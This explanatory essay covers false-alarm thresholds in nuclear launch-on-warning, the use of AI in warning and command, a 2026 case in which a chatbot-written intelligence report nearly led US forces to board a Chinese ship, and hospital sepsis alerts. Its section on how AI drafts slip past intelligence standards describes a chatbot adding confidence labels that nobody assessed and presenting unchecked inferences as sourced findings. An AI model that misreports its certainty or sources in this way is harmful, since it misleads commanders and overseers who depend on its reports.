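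In the threshold formula, the benefit of launching on warning is only what it adds to retaliating later, mainly from submarines. Suppose that starting a nuclear war by mistake does 1,000 units of harm and that saving the land-based missiles from a real attack prevents 50. Launching then requires confidence above 1,000/1,050, or about 95%. If saving them prevents only 10, the threshold is about 99%. The cities under attack do not enter the calculation, because launching early doesn't protect them. Defenders of launch on warning can reply that the formula leaves out deterrence, since having the option makes an attack less likely even if no president should ever use it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether submarines alone would deter a potential attacker, and evidence from false alarms cannot settle that question.

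The Soviet Union took another approach in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If leaders could not be reached and nuclear weapons were already exploding on Soviet territory, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Blair was uneasy that the system was so automated and controlled by so few people. But because Perimeter required explosions, which are far harder to mistake than a satellite signal, leaders could hold back when they had only a warning.

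In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration kept the American capability to launch under attack but wrote that the United States does not rely on it for a credible response.

### Too few attacks to learn from

A president who needs 95% confidence that an attack is real cannot get it from the historical record. False displays of a mass attack appeared on four days between January 1979 and June 1980, or about one day in 137. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day was 1 in 100,000, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of about 0.14% after such a display. If a crisis had raised the chance to 1 in 1,000 a day, the same display would have justified 12% confidence. If working satellites that would miss a mass attack only once in 1,000 times also showed nothing, the 12% would fall to about 0.014%.

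The false alarm rate in this calculation comes from experience, but the chances of an attack and of the satellites missing one are guesses. Wright points out that low tension in November 1979 made officers skeptical from the start, which was sensible. They were using a base rate that nobody could measure and that could change within days.

If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the data are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a probability of up to about 3/*n* per trial. About 65 years of missile warning without an attack are thus compatible with a risk of up to 4.6% a year. Four false Threat Assessment Conferences are too few for this approximation, but the exact calculation shows that they are compatible with half of such conferences being about a real attack. No one can check whether a "medium" rating from NORAD is calibrated, because that would require many ratings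 and a fair number of attacks.

Officers hold seven conferences a day, which give them plenty of data on harmless events, so they can learn to recognize them. They have to rely on exercises to learn what a real attack looks like, and those exercises are based on what their designers expect an enemy to do.

### AI in warning and command

The same imbalance complicates plans to use AI. American officials want it mainly for sorting and combining data. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, SAC's successor, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders handle more information and decide faster, but must never make the decisions. Much of this work is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the warning system already uses AI. AI can also influence leaders before an alert, through intelligence that shapes what they expect, as with the AI-written report about a Chinese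 ship in 2026.

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Russia had made no matching public commitment by the end of 2024.

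The word "informing" matters because a promise about only the final decision would permit an AI system to assess the sensor data, declare that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. That person might have five minutes to decide and no other evidence. None of these promises includes a way for other countries to verify it.

AI could plausibly reduce false alarms. Trained on thousands of harmless events, a program could learn to recognize sunlight on clouds, a falling rocket body or a routine Soviet-style test, and it could compare all the sensors in less time than it takes to convene a conference. In June 1980, it might have detected within a second that no sensor data supported the numbers, and the crews would not have had to go to their aircraft twice. Faster checking would also leave the president more of the available time.

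One argument against such a program is that developers have no real attacks to train it on and would have to use simulated ones. A simulated attack caused the false alarm of November 9, 1979. A program trained on such simulations might have found a nearly perfect match and reported an attack with very high confidence. It would do better if it also received the raw sensor data and gave enough weight to the absence of detections, but its developers would have no real attack on which to test that weighting. An unfamiliar event, such as the launch of a new type of rocket, could also produce a confident error that had not appeared in testing.

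Combining the data can also leave officers unable to catch the mistake. In June 1980, officers could see the false missile counts and the silent sensors on the same board and notice that they disagreed. If one program merges the readings into a single assessment and sends it to every command post, a fault in the program will give every post the same wrong assessment. Calling NORAD for a second opinion would not help if NORAD were looking at the same program's output and could not explain it. AI is safer as an additional check that cannot start a precaution on its own, with the sensor readings still displayed beside its output.

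## An AI-written intelligence report about a Chinese ship, 2026

The officers who doubted NORAD's displays could check the sensor readings themselves, but a commander who receives a written intelligence report often has only the report. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The claim had come from an AI chatbot, and officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

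### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

Almost everything publicly known about the episode comes from CNN's anonymous sources. Four of them described plans to intercept the ship. In a passage of the story reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), only two sources say armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source say military aircraft were in the air. Schuler (2026) describes the earlier steps in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

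| Step | What CNN's sources described | What the published accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo | The wording of the question |
| Answer | The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo | How it arrived at the answer, and whether it expressed any doubt |
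| Report | The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report | Whether a supervisor approved it, and what caveats it carried |
| Circulation | The report went out within the military | Who forwarded it |
| Preparation | Boarding teams got ready and aircraft took off | Who gave the orders, and on what conditions |
| Check | Officials examined the underlying intelligence just before the operation and called it off | What made them look, and how long the check took |

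The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). A different command runs American operations in the Middle East, so the people planning the boarding probably didn't know the analyst and had only the document to rely on. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) notes that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

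CNN published without an official confirmation or denial. Schuler writes that the Pentagon and the command did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story writes that they declined to comment. One source called the report "entirely false", which fits the decision to call off the operation, although CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The source also said that the report "almost started a war", but this is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding that never happened.

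The chatbot may have made something up (a hallucination), as most coverage says, but it could also have misread an ambiguous cargo description, confused two ships, or correctly summarized an intercept that was itself wrong. The cause matters for prevention because comparing the answer with the original documents would expose an invention or a misreading, but not a false statement in the documents.

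The claim was also believable. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that American special forces boarded another ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025 and seized Chinese-made parts that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile program. Officers who knew of that seizure had some reason to expect another suspicious cargo, but less reason to expect nuclear components, which are much rarer than missile parts.

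### What a confidence level means

American intelligence agencies have rules meant to stop uncertain claims from looking certain. The agencies adopted these rules in 2007, after wrongly assessing Iraq's weapons, and revised them in 2015. Intelligence Community Directive 203 covers how analysts reason and express uncertainty, and Directive 206 covers how they describe their sources.

Directive 203 distinguishes how likely something is from how good the grounds are for thinking so. For likelihood, it gives each phrase a range.

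| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts rate the basis for their judgments as low, moderate or high confidence. The directive doesn't define these levels, but major assessments, such as the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear program, often include a note that does. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or the question allows a solid judgment, though that judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating. Low confidence means that the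 information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

The threshold formula uses "confidence" to mean the probability itself, which is easy to confuse with how well supported a judgment is. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst might think it likely that a ship is carrying weapons parts but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one intercepted message. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, to avoid confusion.

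A commander needs the likelihood to judge whether an action passes its threshold, although a range as wide as 55–80% may straddle the threshold. The commander also needs the confidence level to judge how far the likelihood might move with more evidence. When confidence is low, a check is more likely to change the decision, so it is more worth waiting for. "Likely, with low confidence" is therefore a reason to find out more about the ship before boarding it.

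Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources, usually in endnotes, and to describe what affects the quality of those sources, such as how old the information is, whether the source had direct access to it, and whether someone may have planted it to deceive. Directive 203 encourages a short summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole, and requires analysts to separate what the sources contain from their own inferences. A report on the ship that followed these rules might have explained that the manifest listed certain industrial parts, that an intercepted message mentioned a delivery, that the link to a nuclear program was the analyst's inference, and that nobody had seen the cargo.

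### How an AI draft can get past the rules

Accounts of the episode mention no confidence level, caveat or AI label on the report. Officials learned that AI had helped write it only when they investigated it, which suggests that it had no clear label. Schuler writes that the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers normally take that format as a sign that a trained analyst has weighed the sources, but a chatbot can reproduce it even when no one has.

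The directives may not have applied. They govern finished analysis, but the military also circulates large amounts of raw and tactical reporting under other rules. An AI-written inference sent out as a raw report would be exempt from the requirement to separate evidence from judgment, and readers might mistake it for something a source had reported.

A report can appear to meet the standards without meeting them. A chatbot asked for a standard report may add "moderate confidence" because such reports usually contain a similar phrase, even though nobody has assessed the evidence. The endnotes can also be accurate but misleading. They might correctly cite the manifest and the intercept, while the report wrongly infers from them a nuclear program that neither document mentions. A reviewer who checks only that the citations exist would approve the report.

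When a report combines public and secret information, readers may also think that the two kinds of source independently support the same conclusion, when one chatbot has read both and supplied the connection between them. An error by the chatbot would then be a common-cause failure, undermining both apparent lines of support at once.

Directive 203 requires each agency to evaluate its reports against the standards, but an agency can do this by grading a sample after publication. Those grades may improve the next year's reports, but they would come too late to stop a boarding planned for the same week.

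A 2024 federal framework addressed the problem more directly by requiring agencies to put a recognizable warning on any intelligence analysis they circulated that came solely from AI. The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's policy on AI in national security, which the Trump administration has since revoked. The requirement might not have covered the ship report, because an analyst chose the question, supplied the intelligence and sent out the result, so the report did not come "solely" from AI. A rule requiring a label on any conclusion AI contributed to would be harder to avoid, but if most reports carried the label, readers would probably stop noticing it.

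### How caveats get lost

People also leave uncertainty out of intelligence reports. In October 2002 a classified American estimate introduced its main finding on Iraq's weapons with the words "we judge that". The public version omitted those words and stated the judgment as fact. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticized this in 2004, after inspectors had failed to find the weapons.

Each person who summarizes a report has a reason to shorten it, and caveats are easy to cut because the main claim still makes sense without them. If four people pass a report along and each has an 80% chance of keeping a caveat, it reaches the end 41% of the time. The last reader can't tell a claim that never had a caveat from one whose caveat someone cut. A chatbot that turns notes into a polished report is another summarizer in the chain, and the first caveat that may be lost is that the claim came from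 a chatbot.

Retellings of CNN's story changed it in similar ways within a day. According to the text that Slashdot reprints, officials found the error in the analyst's report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead says that the analyst found it. CNN described preparations to board the ship, but according to Brittiney V's headline, the United States almost struck it, which would lead readers to overestimate how violent the plan was.

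Important information can also fail to reach the people who need it. During the same war, an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. The military had used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note that one of them was a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people rather than AI. Both accounts could be true, since people decide whether anyone reads the notes on a target before a strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI center, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

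### Whether the check worked

On a favorable reading, human oversight worked. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that officials halted the operation before any action at sea, and the ship continued its voyage. Aircraft can return to base and boarding teams can stand down. If the ship might soon have reached a port where nobody could inspect it, it was reasonable to prepare while others checked the intelligence, just as it was reasonable for American bomber crews to start their engines before anyone had confirmed an attack.

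Boarding a ship can be a way to verify a report, since someone eventually has to look in the hold. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none. No AI was involved in that error, and it ended in embarrassment without any fighting. In the 2026 case, an armed boarding without consent during a war would have been a far more dangerous way to check the cargo, although the war may also have made a friendly inspection harder to arrange.

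The less favorable reading is that the military prepared to act before it had adequately verified the report. The officials seem to have found the error by examining the intelligence behind the report, and most of that intelligence must have existed before the first aircraft took off. A cargo ship travels at perhaps 15 knots, so they probably had hours or days to look at it, whereas officers in a missile alert have minutes. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching them. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. If they produced 10,000 AI-assisted reports, 1% of the reports had serious errors, and reviewers caught 95% of those, five flawed reports would still get through.

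The second reading has more support. The preparations were reversible and may have been sensible, but nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone had made the boarding conditional on a check. One success is also weak evidence that a check is reliable, as with the NORAD false alarms.

The main official response in the days after CNN's story was a letter from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) says they asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the ship report and the use of outdated map data in a strike on Minab, Iran. They also asked about any similar undisclosed failures. The letter relied on press reports, so it does not independently confirm CNN's account, and IANS mentions no new rule for checking AI-written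 intelligence. The senators wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure that no circulated report contains an AI-generated error. No standard can guarantee that, but commanders can refuse to board a ship until someone has checked the claim against the original evidence.

Investigators could decide between the two readings by finding out why the officials checked the original intelligence. If the boarding orders required the check, it would probably have happened the next time too, but if someone happened to become suspicious, the operation was stopped by luck. A check that began when the report arrived and finished only at the last moment would support the favorable reading, while one that began only after the aircraft had taken off would count heavily against it. Investigators could also count the earlier errors and record who caught each one, at what stage, and whether any led to an operation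 that went ahead.

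## Early-warning scores and sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospital software raises thousands of alerts about patients who may be getting worse, and staff usually know within days which ones did. Researchers have used these records to measure how many alerts are true, how many sick patients the alerts catch and, in a few trials, whether the alerts prevent deaths. These data are far better than those available for military systems. Nobody outside the military can say how often AI-written intelligence reports are wrong, and there have been no real missile attacks to test the warning systems against.

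Many of the alerts are for sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it, according to government figures cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment helps, but early signs such as fever, a fast pulse and rapid breathing have many other causes.

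### A score built from vital signs

Most British hospitals use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out on paper. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the rules. The nurse measures breathing rate, blood oxygen, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings), pulse, alertness and temperature. Each measurement adds 0 to 3 points, more the further it is from normal. Needing extra oxygen adds 2 points.

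The table follows an invented patient two days after bowel surgery, using the point ranges on the college's chart, *National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2)* (2022). Points are in brackets.

| Measurement | 8 a.m. | Noon | 1 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | 21 (2) | 23 (2) |
| Blood oxygen, breathing ordinary air | 96% (0) | 95% (1) | 94% (1) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 124 (0) | 108 (1) | 98 (2) |
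| Pulse | 94 (1) | 104 (1) | 114 (2) |
| Alertness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature | 37.6°C (0) | 37.9°C (0) | 38.5°C (1) |
| Total | 1 | 5 | 8 |

Most nurses would not worry much about any one of the noon readings alone, but their scores add up to 5, the college's threshold for an urgent response. The college's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets a minimum response for each score band.

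| Score | How often to measure again | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Nobody beyond routine care |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more |
| 3 points on one measurement | Every hour | The patient's medical team reviews the case |
| 5–6 | Every hour | A clinician trained in acute illness assesses the patient urgently |
| 7 or more | Continuously | A team with critical care skills comes at once and considers a transfer to intensive care |

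Because the patient scores one point at 8 a.m., staff must repeat the measurements within six hours, and they find the change at noon. In response to the noon score, staff call a doctor and start measuring hourly. An hour later, they find that the blood pressure is still falling. Each mild step produces evidence for or against the next one. Repeating the measurements exposes a slipped sensor or a passing fever, but it uses the same signs as the original alert. The doctor provides an independent check by examining the patient and ordering blood tests. The college advises staff to consider sepsis in anyone with a score of 5 or more who has an infection or is at high risk of one, as this patient is after surgery.

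Staff may override the score only to raise the level of response. A nurse or doctor who is worried should call for help whatever the score, because a score based on six vital signs leaves out most of what an experienced nurse notices, such as a gray complexion or a patient who has stopped eating.

The points are not probabilities, and the same total can mean different things in different patients. Some people with chronic lung disease live with low blood oxygen, and too much oxygen can harm them. Critics worried that the first version of the score encouraged staff to give these patients more oxygen to bring the total down. The 2017 revision added a separate oxygen scale for these patients.

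*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) notes that NEWS2 also raises many false alarms. A review of six studies, summarized in *MultiCardioNet*, found that staff had to assess 7.1 patients to find one who was deteriorating when they used points-based scores, and 4.9 when they used statistical models. This is a precision of about 14% and 20%, respectively, which is tolerable when the response is a visit from a nurse but would be far too low for an automatic transfer to intensive care.

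### Who sees the alert first

Hospitals with electronic records can use software to calculate risk continuously from hundreds of data points. Three American systems from the late 2010s did this, but they differed in what happened between an alert and treatment.

Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, built the Advance Alert Monitor for its 21 hospitals in northern California. Every hour, the software estimates the chance that a ward patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. When the estimate reaches 8%, the software alerts a nurse working remotely, not the ward staff. The remote nurse reads the patient's record and calls a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who has no other patients to look after. That nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor, who decides what to do. The 12-hour warning leaves time for these steps. At the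 8% threshold, the software produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations.

Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the system as 19 of the hospitals adopted it one after another. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert but the hospital had not yet switched the system on. In the first group, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment for age, illness and the general trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower in the first group. They estimate that the program prevented about 520 deaths a year (plausible range 209 to 831).

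The study was observational, since nobody assigned patients or hospitals to the system entirely at random. It also could not show how the program saved lives, because patients in the two groups received much the same treatments and measurements. Escobar and colleagues accept that a broader change in hospital culture might explain the result. But patients who never triggered an alert did about as well before and after the program began, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation.

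Epic, which makes the record software used in many American hospitals, sold a sepsis model that sent alerts straight to clinicians. The model calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. The University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38,455 stays there in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 12% of which involved sepsis. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709.

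An alert from this model raised a patient's chance of sepsis only from 7% to 12%, and the absence of one lowered it to about 5%. Clinicians who reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6 would have made 109 assessments for each case of sepsis that developed in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients they caught had not received timely antibiotics.

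Epic disputed the study. Its own figures were better partly because it had used billing records to define sepsis and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted. A model trained this way can learn to detect doctors' suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test for this, which measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports 87% with data from the whole stay, 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. A doctor who suspected sepsis, ordered tests and then saw the alert might have taken it as a second opinion, even though the order had partly caused the alert.

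The third system, TREWS, came from Johns Hopkins University. It shows the clinician why it has flagged a patient and prompts them to confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. Treatment follows only if they confirm. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians at a hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed list of criteria.

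In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on 590,736 patients whom TREWS had monitored at five hospitals. They analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before receiving antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). Mortality was 18.7% lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. A companion study by Henry and colleagues found that TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, and that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of the ones they evaluated.

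*When the algorithm passes the test* overstates this research by describing it as a trial that showed fewer deaths. Every patient in the comparison had a TREWS alert, so the study measured the benefit of a quick response and could not show what would have happened without the software. Patients with better-staffed teams or more obvious sepsis may also get quicker responses. The researchers adjusted for what they could and, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports, called the result an association. Suchi Saria, who led the project, also founded the company that develops TREWS, according to Scientific American.

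| | Advance Alert Monitor | Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between alert and treatment | Remote nurse, rapid-response nurse, doctor | The clinician who receives the alert | A clinician who confirms or dismisses it |
| Evidence | Observational, 19 hospitals | Observational, one hospital | Observational, five hospitals |
| Size | 548,838 stays | 38,455 stays | 590,736 patients |
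| Precision | Not reported; alerts begin at 8% risk | 12% | Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated |
| Share of cases caught | 49% | 33% | 82% |
| Deaths | 16% lower than without the system | Not measured | 18.7% lower after quick confirmation |

The systems in the table are not directly comparable. Kaiser's predicts deterioration from any cause within 12 hours, while the others look for sepsis, which the two research teams defined differently. The two systems that put a deliberate check before treatment have better results, but they also had better models or more staff, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the check. Another reason for caution is that an earlier randomized trial, which Escobar and colleagues discuss, found that sending alerts to clinicians shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths.

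### Newer models and randomized trials

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). With the threshold set in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, its precision was 13% to 26%, against 7% to 14% for the old version. It still performed well on data from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

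The results also show how much precision depends on the base rate. The model scored the sicker patient higher 92% of the time at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 85% of the time at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet its alerts were right less often in Cleveland, 20% of the time against 26%, because only 1.8% of patients there developed sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

A hospital also could not copy another's threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37. The right setting can also change within one hospital. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the share of patients setting off the old model's alerts in a group of 24 hospitals rose from 9% to 21%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. Many of those patients were seriously ill with the virus, which the usual antibiotic-based sepsis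 treatment does not cure.

The precision figures of 13% to 26% count each patient once, over the whole hospital stay. If clinicians want to know whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, they have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each true one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) criticizes the many studies that report only the more favorable per-patient figure. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate. The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is back, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began before then.

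Wong and colleagues did not study whether the model reduced deaths, but two large randomized trials did so for other systems. SCREEN, published in December 2024, tested an alert in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals. It used one of the simplest rules available, which looks for at least two of three signs: rapid breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The researchers switched on the alert in five wards at a time, in random order. Until then, each ward recorded its alerts without showing them to anyone, which allowed a fair comparison. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports significantly fewer deaths in the hospital within 90 days with the alert on, a reduction of about 15% after adjustment.

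Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* objects that this relative figure makes a small absolute difference sound large, and that the trial did not count deaths after discharge. Both points are fair, but a small absolute difference can still be worth having if the alert costs almost nothing to run and doesn't wear out the staff.

The second trial tested a system called CONCERN in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units that used it and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. CONCERN analyzes what nurses enter in the records, including how often they check on a patient, since nurses tend to check more often on patients who worry them. Epic's first model was criticized for picking up clinicians' suspicions, because an alert adds nothing if it tells doctors what they already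 suspect. CONCERN picks up suspicions on purpose, but it tells doctors about the nurses' worries, which they may not already know.

Less rigorous evidence mostly points the same way. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) examined records of 718,000 patients in British hospital groups and found that deaths fell in all the groups after sepsis screening began. But deaths had already been falling, and after adjustment for that trend, the improvement was significant in two of the three groups that had introduced screening tools. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. The evidence that alerts can save lives is therefore much stronger than it was in 2021, but it does not extend to every product. No randomized trial has shown that the most widely used American product reduces deaths.

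### Why staff stop responding

*When the algorithm passes the test* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's model in 2023. Escobar and colleagues describe an earlier study in which frontline nurses largely ignored the score from an automated version of the original NEWS, and neither hospital deaths nor intensive care admissions changed. Staff who do take alerts seriously can find them distressing. MedCity News (2021) reported that Epic's warnings made nurses wonder each time whether they were failing the patient.

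People who ignore alerts may be reacting sensibly to poor ones, so it takes an experiment to show that the number of alarms matters. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gave 15 participants patient monitors with the factory settings and another 15 monitors adjusted to each patient's condition. The adjusted monitors sounded less often, and the participants using them responded to a larger share of the alarms. Across all 30 participants, those who felt more overloaded answered fewer alarms, and perceived workload accounted for 29% of the variation. The sample is small, but the difference between the groups supports the idea that people pay more attention to alarms when there are fewer of them.

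In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton told participants that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms they would hear were true. Most participants then answered roughly that share of the alarms. This is a poor strategy when the alarms are indistinguishable. If a 25% chance of a real emergency justifies checking one alarm, it justifies checking all of them, and someone who answers a quarter of them at random will miss three quarters of the emergencies.

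*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* had people inspect products, half of which were faulty, with help from an alarm that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Participants relied too little on the better alarm, which was more accurate than they were, and too much on the worse one. Feedback on their performance improved their use of the better alarm but not of the worse one. Hospital staff often get no such feedback, because the patient moves to another ward before anyone knows whether the alert was correct.

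One remedy is for the alarm to show how likely it is to be true. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed this "likelihood alarm" in 1988. Their participants had to keep a moving target on track while watching numbers for signs of trouble. An automated monitor estimated how likely trouble was and reported it in several grades, by color or synthetic speech. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. Participants could finish what they were doing before responding to an alarm, unless it showed that trouble was likely.

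Softer wording alone does less. In *The message matters* (2024), participants searched breast scans for cancer while a computer marked suspicious areas. It told some participants that a cancer was "present" and others that one was "likely", and both groups made the same number of false alarms. This fits the earlier result, because attaching "likely" to every mark doesn't help people decide which marks deserve more attention. NEWS2 works more like Sorkin's alarm, since a 5 and a 9 look different on the chart and require different staff to respond.

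Kaiser spares its ward staff the false alarms by sending alerts to remote nurses whose whole job is to deal with them. Escobar and colleagues point out that Kaiser could share the cost of these nurses among 21 hospitals, and that many hospitals could not afford them. The University of Michigan's children's hospital sorts its alerts at the bedside instead. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes how a deliberately oversensitive alert leads to a second screen, after which the team gathers at the bedside to decide on treatment. *From perception to response* (2026) argues that researchers should report how often staff acknowledge an alert, go to the patient and change the treatment. Without those figures, readers of a trial that found no benefit can't tell whether the alert was bad or whether it was good but staff didn't respond to it.

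### Antibiotics before confirmation

The most reliable check for sepsis is to grow bacteria from a blood sample, but this usually takes a day or more, and doctors can't leave a patient with severe sepsis untreated for that long. In studies cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in deaths. But *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* warns that screening may increase antibiotic use and infections with drug-resistant bacteria. Antibiotics can also cause allergic reactions, kidney damage and severe diarrhea. Some of this harm falls on future patients, so the treating doctor doesn't see it.

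As a rough calculation, suppose that 1,000 patients set off an alert with 20% precision, and that a tenth of those with sepsis will die, which is close to the rate in the study of Epic's second version. Of the 200 patients with sepsis, 20 will die if doctors treat them at once. Waiting an hour to examine everyone raises the number of deaths by 4%, or 0.8. Treating everyone immediately avoids those extra deaths but gives antibiotics to 800 people who don't need them. By the threshold formula, immediate treatment is worthwhile only if a needless dose does, on average, less than a thousandth of the harm of a death, and reasonable doctors could disagree about whether it does.

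The decision is easier for patients already in shock, with dangerously low blood pressure. If 80% of 1,000 such patients have sepsis and a third of those will die, waiting the same hour leads to about 11 more deaths, while immediate treatment gives needless antibiotics to only 200.

Official guidance also gives doctors longer to check for infection before giving antibiotics when sepsis is less likely or the early-warning score is lower. The 2021 international sepsis guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour if sepsis is highly likely or the patient may be in septic shock. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they allow up to three hours for a rapid investigation. In 2024 NICE, England's guideline body, tied the time limits for patients with suspected sepsis to NEWS2, allowing one hour at a score of 7 or more, three hours at 5 or 6, and six hours at 1 to 4.

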